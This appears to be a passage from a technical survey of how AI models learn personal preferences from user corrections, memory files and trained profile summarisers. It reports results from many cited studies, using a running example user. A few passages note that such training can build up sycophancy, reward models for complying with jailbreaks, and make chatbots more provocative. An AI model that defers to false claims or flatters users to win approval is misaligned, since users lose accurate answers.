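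The personalisation tests used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. The judge, also Qwen3-8B, preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions (about three weight updates), and in over 95% after 200. Models trained with SDPO matched and sometimes beat the original model even when the original had the user's profile in its prompt.

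In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. Kleine Buening and colleagues also taught Qwen3-8B three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, and it kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. The three preferences were compatible, so the test does not show how SDPO would handle a preference that applies only to some requests.

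The model would learn more slowly from real users. The simulated users were told to comment only on the preference under test, so almost every reply was useful. If between 18% and 38% of a real user's follow-ups contain feedback, collecting 50 pieces of feedback would take roughly 130 to 280 messages, and much of that feedback would be about other things. The judge was also told to ignore factual correctness, so the win rates don't show whether the summaries became less accurate.

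Each of these runs trained a separate model for one simulated user. If Ana shared a model with someone who likes explanations and both sent the same prompt, SDPO would pull the same probabilities in opposite directions, much as pooled RLHF does. A developer would need to give each user an adapter, or let users with similar tastes share one.

### Noise in real follow-ups

When a follow-up has nothing to do with the response, SDPO seems to ignore it. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asked for a friendly email about a project and then asked for 27 times 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. Related requests are probably harder to handle. If Ana gets her function and writes "now add tests", the hindsight version may give tests a higher probability in the first answer. SDPO could then train the model to add tests unasked, although she was satisfied with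 the function and had moved on.

Liu and colleagues found that learning from real corrections can make a model worse at other tasks. They took 20,000 responses that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer each request again, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint provided. They then fine-tuned small models on the new answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, rose from 6.38 to 6.86 when the complaints were used. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, and Mistral-7B's fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when users have already stated their wishes in full.

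Praise can mislead too. In logs from LMArena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and users were praising the model for complying. Users also often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. Behavioural signals have similar problems. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that optimising a chatbot to get replies made its messages more controversial, possibly because provocation keeps people talking.

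Corrections can also be wrong. If Ana insists that a slow function is fast, the hindsight version may defer to her, and SDPO would then make the accurate statement less likely. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, warn that repeating this kind of training can build up sycophancy. They advise adapting to a user's preferences without treating her approval as evidence that a claim is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that SDPO can't by itself distinguish honest from malicious feedback.

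### What filtering changes

The effect of filtering depends on the method. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B run with 14,000 random WildChat conversations in place of WildFeedback, whose conversations had already been selected for feedback. The gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the maths and coding score fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 1.5. Filtering matters much more for RLHI, where guided rewrites improved the overall result with real users' requests by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it.

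Jin and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a reward model, with the persona in its input, scored it above the original. They also dropped pairs in which the original was short or scored very badly, or in which the rewrite scored much higher, because unclear prompts often produce such pairs. A filter like this may remove the corrections that personalisation needs. Jin and colleagues count "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise, and Ana's dislike of explanations fits that description. If the reward model still scores explained code higher with her persona in its input, the filter will discard her correction.

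Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of WildChat feedback and fixed about 572 labels (0.3% of the data) where users had complained about a justified refusal. When refusing was right, the reward model scored the refusal higher in 28.5% of tests without the fix and 90.4% with it. But on harmless requests, the fix reduced how often the model scored the helpful answer higher, from 97.0% of tests to 72.0%. A developer who filters complaints about refusals should therefore test both kinds of request.

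### Extracting the correction before training

Wang and colleagues use a judge model to check whether each user reply contains a real correction as it arrives. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint, which replaces the raw message in hindsight distillation. Every reply also gets a score of +1, 0 or −1 for ordinary reinforcement learning, so a reply like "thanks, looks good" still contributes to training.

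The hint can change some token probabilities so sharply that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the log-ratio for each token to between −1 and +1, so the filler word's −2.30 would become −1. When the judge proposes several hints, the researchers choose the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens the least. Learning was slower when they chose a hint at random.

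They tested the system on three simulated users who gave an assistant tasks based on school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

| Method | Separate model for each user | One model for all three |
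|---|---|---|
| Distillation from hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Scores only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints and scores together | 15.0 | 10.3 |

Sharing a model helped here, but the three users had different jobs, so the model could choose a style based on the task. The test does not show what would happen if two users wanted different things from the same request.

Hwang and colleagues keep a list of written guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise it as evidence accumulates. Both the student and the teacher in the distillation read this list, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. With simulated users, plain distillation on the raw history won 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, depending on which model they trained. Adding the guesses and a running summary raised this to 88.2% to 92.1%. Plain distillation sometimes performed worse as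 the history grew, while the version with guesses stayed stable.

Written notes can also work without any training. Wang and colleagues tested two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, with their three simulated users. Each system needed 15.1 sessions on average, almost the same number as the best training method with a separate model for each user.

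## Keeping corrections in a written memory without retraining

The most common way to keep a correction is to write it down. When Ana tells her assistant "just the code from now on", the system saves a note such as "Ana prefers code without explanation" and adds it to the prompt for each later request. This needs no training, so the note can take effect with her next request.

### From a correction to a line in the prompt

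A memory system has to write notes, merge them with older ones, retrieve them and apply them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple design that illustrates each step.

After the user gives feedback, a language model checks whether it contains any personal information. If so, as with "Just the code from now on", the model condenses the feedback into a short note. The system ignores other feedback, such as "Thank you". It stores each note with its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

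Before adding the note, the system finds the most similar existing note. If the similarity is above a set threshold, a language model combines the two into one text, which replaces the old note. For example, an existing note that says "Ana prefers short answers" might become "Ana prefers short answers and code without explanation". If no existing note is similar enough, the system adds the new one separately.

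When Ana sends a new request, the system computes the request's embedding and retrieves the few notes closest to it. A language model removes the irrelevant ones and puts the rest in the prompt. The model that answers Ana then has to follow them. If any of these steps fails, Ana gets three paragraphs of explanation again and can't tell which one failed.

A simpler option is a memory file, which the model reads in full before every reply. This takes up more of the prompt, but it doesn't rely on a search that could miss a note.

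Current assistants offer both automatic memory and instructions that users write themselves. Vonk (2026) found in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity can all remember things from earlier conversations. ChatGPT also lets users write a standing instruction for every chat, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid ones. Projects, which are folders of chats with their own files, can have separate instructions. Ana can probably get the most dependable results today by writing "code only" as a standing instruction, because a model then doesn't have to detect her correction or retrieve it later. She could put the opposite instruction in a project for a language she is learning.

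Automatic memory saves her this work but relies on a model's interpretation. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, notes that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's memory in April 2025 as a way to repeat yourself less, and that Google released a tool in March 2026 for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. He objects that such a log contains more of a system's interpretations than of what people said. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, complains that these assistants may remember too much. That is one journalist's experience, but researchers have found similar problems in controlled tests.

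### Asking first and learning from mistakes

Liang's team, from Meta, Princeton and Duke, built their memory for a method called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). When a request arrives, the agent searches its notes. If it's still unclear what the user wants, the agent asks a question and saves the answer. It then carries out the request using the notes and any answer. If the user objects to the result, it updates the notes.

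Asking questions helps when an agent lacks information, but only a correction helps when it is confident and wrong. The first time Ana requests a function, the agent might ask whether she wants an explanation and save her "no". Months later, she starts learning Rust and requests a function in that language. The saved note seems to cover this request, so the agent gives her code without an explanation and doesn't ask whether she wants one. Only her complaint can show that the note was too broad.

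Liang and colleagues derive a bound that includes both kinds of mistake:

expected mistakes = O( K + γ · T · m^(−k) )

T is the number of requests, and the user's preferences change at most K times over those requests. The symbol γ is the share of requests for which the agent's information leaves real doubt about the right action. For each of these, the agent asks k questions with m possible answers. The O means that the number of mistakes is at most a constant times the expression in brackets, and in the proof that constant is one.

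Each time the user's preferences change, the agent makes one mistake, which the user then corrects, so K changes add K mistakes to the bound. When the agent is in doubt about a request, each question with m possible answers cuts the chance of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, so after k questions that chance is at most m^(−k). Suppose Ana makes 1,000 requests, changes her preferences five times and leaves the agent in doubt on a fifth of her requests. Without questions, the bound is 5 + 200 = 205 mistakes. Asking one question with four possible answers per doubtful request lowers it to 5 + 50 = 55, and asking two lowers it to 5 + 12.5 = 17.5.

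They also prove that asking only when in doubt is not enough when preferences change. In the proof, a user switches between two options once, at a random time, and nothing in her requests reveals the switch. An agent that ignores corrections and asks only when in doubt will be wrong on at least a quarter of requests on average, while one that updates its notes after the first complaint will be wrong once. Asking about every request would also reveal the switch, but then the memory would save the user no effort.

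The proofs assume that users answer truthfully and correct every mistake, and that each correction reveals the right action. If Ana complained about only one wrong answer in four, each change would lead to four mistakes on average.

The experiments used two sets of simulated tasks. In one, 40 users asked a robot in a home or office to fetch or put away objects. Their preferences depended on circumstances. For example, a user might normally want black coffee but prefer herbal tea when drowsy. In the other, 20 users asked a shopping agent to buy one of three products, or none if every product had a feature they rejected. The agent, GPT-4o, could ask one question per task. It learned each user's preferences with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent repeated the learning tasks before a second test.

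| Success rate | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In their text, Liang and colleagues give 67.9% and 70.5% as results from after the change, but their tables place both before it.

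On the robot tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory after users' preferences changed. Once it had a note it was confident in, it stopped asking, so it kept bringing herbal tea to a user who now wanted coffee. But on the shopping tasks, the same agent scored twice as high as the one without memory, though 14 points below PAHF.

Corrections account for most of PAHF's advantage. Adding questions raised test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, although it prevented many mistakes while the agent was still learning. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF did better on the robot tasks, scoring 82.3% before the change and 78.8% after it, but about three points worse in shopping. In all these tests the simulated users objected to every mistake, whereas Ana may just delete the explanation without objecting.

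### Preferences that users don't spell out

People often show how they want an assistant to behave only through their reactions to it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems can learn from such reactions. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers what they call interaction preferences, such as how much an assistant should explain, whether it should ask before acting and whether it should send unprompted reminders. Ana's dislike of explanations is one such preference.

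The benchmark has four simulated users, based on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The researchers changed names and places so that models could not recognise the characters. Each user has 14 preferences, each with one setting for work and one for private life. The two settings differ for 18 of the 56 preferences. Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with the assistant. In 94 of them, the user reacts to the assistant's behaviour without naming the setting they want. In the other five, a bad experience leads the user to change one preference. The assistant then faces new tasks in which it must choose a setting, and it can use the earlier sessions only through its memory.

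Li and colleagues compared three systems that retrieve notes with a memory file, which a language model writes by condensing old conversations. One of the three systems searches the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS first have a language model extract what seems worth keeping. All three search with the user's latest message and add up to ten results to the prompt. The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

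| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right at work and in private life, where these differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Memory file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Right setting given in the prompt | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time. The assistants without memory did barely better, and the retrieval systems added almost nothing. The memory file added 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6). Its benefit ranged from about 20 points for one user to less than 5 for two others, so four users are too few to say how much a typical person would gain.

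### Notes that the search does not find

To find out why retrieval helped so little, Li and colleagues checked whether the assistant's prompt contained an applicable preference when it made each choice. It did in only 7 of 334 cases with the three retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the memory file.

In two cases traced in detail, the systems had stored the preference but not retrieved it. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and all four memories contained the objection. When the assistant next had to decide whether to contact this user unprompted, the raw-message search returned the old reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events. Only the assistant with the memory file made the right choice.

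Search by similarity seems badly suited to this kind of preference. Ana's request for a function that parses dates resembles her earlier conversations about dates far more than it resembles her instruction "just the code from now on". Mem0 worked about as well as training a separate model for each user in the OpenClaw-RL tests, but the three simulated users in those tests set similar school tasks every time, so an old complaint probably resembled the next request.

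Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMem*, found the same weakness with a different kind of data. They generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for ten synthetic users and asked memory systems about each user's circumstances, habits and preferences. They had a language model sort samples of the failures by cause. In more than 93% of the sampled failures, the retrieved evidence was irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous. The rest were errors by the model that wrote the answer.

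The systems scored between 52% and 57% when the query named a user's habit. With the same memories, they scored 5% to 10% when the query described only a situation, such as a Sunday morning with coffee just poured, and the assistant had to work out which habit was relevant.

A developer could keep notes about how to answer the user in a short list that goes into every prompt, and use search only for facts about projects, people and events. The list must stay short, but condensing it can remove details. One of Xie's synthetic users said in a single email that they preferred detailed technical white papers. A system called SimpleMem answered correctly about this preference for nine months. As records of workshops and cooking accumulated, SimpleMem stopped retrieving the email, and its summary of how the user liked to learn no longer mentioned white papers. A correction that Ana makes only once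 could disappear in the same way.

### Work preferences in private life

The assistant did worse with the memory file when a user wanted different things at work and in private life. It got both preferences right in 14.4% of these cases, compared with 21.8% without the file. In 26.9% of the cases with the file, it applied the preference from one context in the other.

For example, one user asked the assistant in a private conversation to deal with one task at a time. The memory file listed this under a general heading. When the user later corrected the assistant in a work conversation, the file listed the correction only as a narrow exception. In a later work task, the user wanted related items organised together, but three of the four models went through them one at a time in every repeat.

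Over-application is the use of a remembered preference where the user does not want it. *BenchPreS* tests for it in messages to third parties, where a user's own tastes may be out of place. In its tests, models that followed stored preferences more closely also over-applied them more often. For example, if Ana's stored note says to leave out explanations and she asks for a tutorial for a new colleague, an assistant that follows the note might leave out explanations the colleague needs.

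Storing the context with a preference can help, but if Ana says "skip the explanation" only once, during a work task, the assistant still has little evidence of how widely to apply it. PAHF would apply the note and wait for her to complain. If the assistant instead asked "Always, or just for this project?" when saving the note, Ana's one answer could prevent several mistakes.

### When the model has the note but does not follow it

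Finding the right note doesn't guarantee that the reply will follow it. Li and colleagues put the correct setting and its definition directly in the prompt, so no storage or retrieval error was possible. The assistant chose the right setting 99% of the time. They had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate from 1 to 5 how well the reply and actions followed that setting, and counted a score of 4 or more as a pass.

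When the assistant had chosen correctly, 95% of the replies passed for 25 settings, but only 60% passed for the other five: short answers, hidden reasoning, few alternative solutions, and two ways of asking the user for missing information.

| The five difficult settings | Without memory | With the right setting in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant chose the right setting | 33% | 96% |
| Reply followed it | 24% | 59% |

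When given the user's preference, the models made the correct choice 63 points more often, but their replies followed the preference only 35 points more often. In one case, the assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then wrote a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The models also asked too few questions and acted on assumptions about missing information.

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' default habits. For most preferences, a note in the prompt seems to be enough if the system can find it. But Ana's preference is close to two of the five exceptions, short answers and hidden reasoning. Training on pooled ratings has taught the model to explain its code, and her note has to overcome that training on every request. This is a good reason to train the model towards her preference as well as keep the note. A developer could also have a second model check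 each draft against the note, but MemPABench did not test this.

### Keeping up with changed preferences

A memory system has to replace preferences that have changed without losing those that still hold. This is hard for systems that merge notes. Xie and colleagues tested systems on preferences that had just changed, after six months of history and again after 15. The score of A-Mem, which rewrites existing notes to include new information, fell from 89% to 39%, and the score of SimpleMem, which combines related memories, fell from 89% to 47%. The score of HippoRAG2, which adds each new statement beside the old ones, fell less, from 88% to 63%. Repeated merging seems to blur a user's current preferences with earlier ones. PAHF also merges similar notes, but its robot test, with only 30 tasks per user in each phase, was probably too short to reveal the problem.

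Keeping every version creates a different problem, because the model has to pick out the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that models sometimes answer with an old value even when the update is in the prompt. In one test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the item asked about.

The cause seems to be attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its prompt. If a prompt contains five old values and one current value, and all six match the question equally well, the old values together receive five-sixths of the weight. Even when a model failed to use the current value and answered wrongly, Guo and colleagues could still read that value from its internal state. A simple classifier gave it an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in a Llama model.

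Larger models handle simple cases but still struggle with long chains of updates. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly even with 256 old values. Given logs of 2,048 dependent operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space. Both got all 40 right when the prompt contained a summary of the current state. It therefore seems best to keep the history in storage and put only the current preference in the prompt.

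Users don't always say when their preferences change. Ana might mention that she has started teaching a programming course, and from then on want explanations that she can pass on to her students. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a new preference from life events like this. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra chose the current preference 27% of the time and a Gemini 4 model 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these figures to 49% and 69%. So part of the difficulty is noticing the change, but the models often chose wrongly even when the user had stated it.

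*STALE* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using 400 scenarios in which later events make a memory outdated without anyone saying so. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was out of date but still failed to act on the new information. They were also easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a memory system called LightMem failed to adapt in 78.6% of the STALE cases in which it had already retrieved the updated evidence.

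One remedy is to work out which old notes a new event affects when the event is saved, instead of leaving this to the model that answers. STALE introduces a system that does this, called CUPMem. Xiong and colleagues compared it with methods that use fewer tokens, on a subset of the scenarios adapted so that an agent returned to a team after an absence. CUPMem scored 81%, and the other methods scored between 30% and 33%. But CUPMem used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as the others.

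A system also has to decide how much evidence it needs before it changes a note. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from more than a million social-media events. They treated isolated contradictions as noise and accepted a lasting preference only if it had strong support, such as 20 saves, comments or other explicit signals. They set the threshold for a short-term interest at 3. Such caution makes sense for likes and skipped posts, but an explicit "from now on" from Ana should take effect immediately.

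Several recent systems record how a preference has changed instead of just overwriting it. *TransMem* (2026) saves each change as a separate record and follows the links between records when it retrieves them. With two Qwen models, it had the best overall scores on two tests of personal memory. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give each record four fields, which for Ana might read:

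wants code without explanation | evidence: message 212 | scope: Python at work | status: active

The scope could keep the preference out of her Rust lessons, and the evidence lets her check where the note came from. If she later asks for explanations, the status becomes "superseded". If she only asks the assistant to stop using the note, it becomes "retracted", since she hasn't said she wants the opposite. An ordinary language model may not write such records reliably, so Lu and colleagues trained a model to write them.

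## Training the model to write and use a record of the user

A written memory can fail because the model records the wrong thing or because it reads a note and does not follow it. MemPABench found both kinds of failure. A developer can train the shared weights on many people's data so that the model better judges what to record and how a record should change an answer. Each user's record stays separate, and Ana's own preference remains a line of text that she can read and delete.

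### Rewarding a summary for the choices it predicts

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced a method called PLUS. It trains two language models together. One is a summariser, which writes a short profile of the user. The other is a user-conditioned reward model that reads this profile instead of taking in a user vector. Training repeats four steps:

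1. The summariser reads a few of the user's past conversations, including the responses she chose and rejected, and writes a summary z of at most 50 or 100 words.
2. The reward model reads z and scores two responses to a different prompt.
3. The summary earns a reward of log σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ), where y₁ is the response that the user really chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes summaries that earned more than expected more likely.
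4. The reward model's weights change to predict the same choices better from the summaries.

The reward in step 3 is the usual reward-model loss with its sign reversed. Suppose Ana chose code without an explanation over code with one. If her summary is "interested in Python and date formats", the reward model may assign her choice a probability of 10%, which gives a reward of −2.3. If the summary is "prefers code without explanation" and the probability rises to 90%, the reward is −0.1. Over many users, the summariser learns to record preferences and leave out topics.

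An earlier method, *RLPF*, also trained a summariser on how useful its summaries were for predicting behaviour. RLHI also gave its reward model a written persona, but did not train the persona's writer in this way. PLUS also trains the reward model that reads the summaries, which proved essential. On simulated users who judge responses by either helpfulness or honesty, a trained summariser paired with a frozen reward model reached 42% to 53% accuracy. A trained reward model with untrained summaries reached about 60%, even when GPT-4o wrote them. Training both gave 69% to 70%.

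The table compares PLUS with other reward models of the same size. In the Pets data, half the simulated users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. The next two columns use datasets that Poddar and colleagues built, in which simulated users have different priorities, and the last two use data from real people in PRISM.

| Reward model | Pets | Helpfulness or honesty | Four priorities | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
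|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 46.2% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL (user vector) | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past choices placed in the prompt | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Untrained summaries | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 59.7% |
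| User's true or self-reported priorities | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS did well with simulated users, even on a new kind of preference. After training only on cats and dogs, it predicted 94% of choices between birds and rabbits, while VPL predicted fewer than half. The results with real people are much weaker. For the 1,000 PRISM participants in the training data, PLUS scored highest on new conversations, but with about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure could be off by three points. For 308 new participants, PLUS did worse than the pooled model. Nam and colleagues suspect that PRISM is too small for the variety of people in it. Even a reward model that was given people's own ratings of their priorities did no better than the pooled one, which is another reason to keep using pooled scores for newcomers.

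Once trained, the summariser does not need labelled choices. When it read ordinary conversations with no rejected responses, its accuracy on the helpfulness-or-honesty data was 68.3%, a point lower. This matters for Ana, who seldom compares two drafts.

The summaries can also help models that took no part in the training. With them, GPT-4o predicted 72.1% of the new PRISM users' choices, up from 65.9%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at 74.4%. When the two models wrote new answers with the summaries in their prompts, those answers beat the default ones 72% and 69% of the time, as judged by the reward model that read self-reported priorities. That reward model predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices correctly, so these win rates are weak evidence that the users themselves would have preferred the new answers. Some of the answers were also clumsy, such as one about why people like cats that linked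 a cat's autonomy to "your appreciation for independence".

### The same request with and without a note

PLUS trains a reward model to read a profile, and the policy can learn to read one in much the same way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, add the summary z to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x, z) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x, z) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

They first train the summariser with the policy frozen, rewarding summaries that lower this loss. They can then train the policy on the same loss, with the finished summaries in its prompt.

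Suppose a developer uses this loss to teach a policy to follow notes like Ana's. The training data might include these three examples:

| Request | Note in the prompt | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that parses dates | "Prefers code without explanation" | Code alone |
| Write a function that parses dates | None | Code with explanation |
| Write a date-parsing tutorial for a new colleague | "Prefers code without explanation" | Code with explanation |

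Here h is how much higher the policy implicitly scores code alone than the other response, which is the quantity inside σ when code alone is preferred. At first the policy ignores notes and h is zero, so the loss on each example is 0.69.

If the developer trains on the first example only, the policy can lower its loss by favouring bare code for everyone, including people who never asked for it. Once h reaches 2.2, the loss is 0.1 on the first example but 2.3 on the second.

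This shortcut stops working when training includes both of the first two examples. Their requests and answers are identical, so a policy that ignores the note must have the same h in both, and any change in h that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. Its average loss can't go below 0.69. The policy has to use the note to get below that. If h is 2.2 with the note and −2.2 without it, the loss is 0.1 on both.

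But these two examples would also fit a policy that drops the explanation whenever it sees Ana's note. That policy would write her colleague a tutorial containing only code, and its loss on the third example would be 2.3. Adding the third example teaches the policy to check the note against the request. The developer should also pair the original request with unrelated notes, such as a preference for metric units. The explained version should then be preferred, as it is with no note.

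The first example comes from Ana's correction and the second from pooled ratings. The third is harder to get because someone has to notice that the assistant over-applied a note, or the developer has to write such cases by hand. POPI's objective doesn't specifically target such cases, since Chen and colleagues assume that a user's preferences hold for every prompt. Their contrast is between users whose summaries call for different answers.

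Chen and colleagues also show that a summary lowers the average loss by the amount of information it adds to the prompt about the user's choice. If everyone's preference is firm, perfect summaries could remove the whole average loss of 0.325 that a pooled model can't avoid on Ana's date-parsing request. If the request already contains the words "code only", the summary doesn't lower the loss at all. Training prompts should therefore leave the preference unstated, as Ana's later requests will.

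On ELIX, a dataset whose simulated users want scientific explanations at one of five educational levels, training made the summaries shorter and more useful. Before training, they averaged 536 tokens, and answers written with them won 47.4% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers. After training, they averaged 53 tokens and the win rate was 63.8%. Brevity alone does not explain the improvement, because answers written with 79-token summaries from the untrained model won only 47.5%. Training the policy as well barely changed the win rate on ELIX, but raised it from 55.4% to 70.1% on Roleplay, which has more complicated personas. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons and was shown the true persona.

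### Giving credit to a note that helps much later

PLUS can test a summary immediately, on a choice from another conversation. In a working assistant, Ana's note may be rewritten dozens of times before it affects an answer. If the model gives a bad answer in the fortieth session, the original note may have been poor, its content may have been lost in a later rewrite, or the model may not have used it.

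Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, pass some credit backwards. Their model, AlignXplore+, writes several summaries of a user's early history, then picks one at random and writes several updates of it using later history. Each summary's immediate reward r is the probability that a second model, reading the summary, gives to the user's real choice. An early summary earns

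R(early) = r(early) + γ · average R(updates)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A summary that mentions Ana's taste in code may do nothing for her next request and still earn a reward through the updates that build on it. For this to work, the second term should go only to the summary that the model went on to update. The training compares early summaries with one another, so a bonus given to all of them would cancel out, and the published formula does not make the restriction explicit. When the researchers removed the term, accuracy with updated summaries fell by 0.5 to 2.6 points. They trained with only one update per history, which is far from forty sessions.

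*DeltaMem* avoids the wait. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaMem*, train an agent that reads one session at a time, searches its existing memory, and then adds or updates entries. A language model had generated the training conversations together with a target memory for the end of each session. The reward measures how closely the agent's memory matches the target:

reward = 0.1 · format + 0.1 · retrieval + 0.8 · 2PR / (P + R)

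The first two terms are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent follows the required format and whether it finds the right old entries. To calculate P and R, the system pairs the agent's entries with target entries of similar meaning and scores each pair by the share of the target entry's keywords that the agent's entry contains. P is the total of these scores divided by the number of entries the agent wrote, and R is the total divided by the number of target entries. Suppose there are two target entries, one for Ana's preference and one for her current project, and the agent writes three entries. One fully matches a target entry, one contains half the keywords of the other target entry, and the third matches nothing. Then P = 1.5/3 = 0.5, R = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the reward is at most 0.68.

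The agent receives this reward straight after the session, even if nobody uses the note. But whoever designs the synthetic data has to know in advance what will matter, and the keyword test is crude. If the keywords for Ana's entry were "code" and "explanation", the note "prefers code with explanation" would get full marks.

Training still helped on independent tests. On the HaluMem benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 68.0 to 80.7 for extracting memories and from 62.5 to 66.4 for using them to answer questions. Updating old memories remained difficult, though the score rose from 31.8 to 41.5. The agent can't delete an entry, so if Ana withdrew her preference, it would have to overwrite the note.

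*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the final answer. The model rewrites its whole memory after each block of conversation, then answers a question using the final version. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, every token written in those two gets a credit of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. A good note about Ana therefore gets the same credit as a useless one written in the same attempt.

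To separate them, the system learns a rubric, a written list of checks, by comparing successful and failed attempts. A frozen copy of the model reads the rubric and recalculates the probability of each token. The credit for token t becomes

Âₜ = A · [ 1 + λ · gₜ · mₜ · (wₜ − 1) ]

Here A is the original credit. The weight wₜ exceeds 1 if the rubric makes the token more likely, and gₜ switches the adjustment off if it doesn't. The factor mₜ is larger for newly written tokens than for copied ones. With the published settings, the increase is at most 14%, so a credit of 1.73 can rise to 1.97. Failed attempts keep their original credit because the rubric is less reliable at finding which token caused a failure. A long-lived note still depends mostly on the shared reward, because the model keeps it by copying it repeatedly, and copied tokens get little of the extra credit.

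The rubric combines general checks, which apply to every user, with personal checks written for a single user. For a simulated user called Malia, whose preferences changed often, a personal check treated anything older than two conversations as stale. Applied to Ana, that check would discard a correction she meant to last. Han and colleagues add personal checks only where the general ones don't cover the failures that occur with a given user. On PersonaMem, the benchmark from which they took their training questions, the full method scored 76.8% and the best competing method 67.5%. The full method's score fell to 70.3% without personal checks, and to 59.6% when they forced personal checks on every user. On three other benchmarks, its lead over the best competitor was never more than 4.2 points and often about one.

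The last method, AlignXada, trains the selection of notes but not the writing of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. In verbal reinforcement learning, a language model revises written instructions in response to scores, and no weights change. AlignXada's instructions tell another model how to cut down a user's profile for one type of task, such as professional emails. The system tries the instructions on 20 examples, scores the resulting answers, and gives the scores and typical failures to the model that revises the instructions. After five revisions, it keeps the version that scored best on separate examples.

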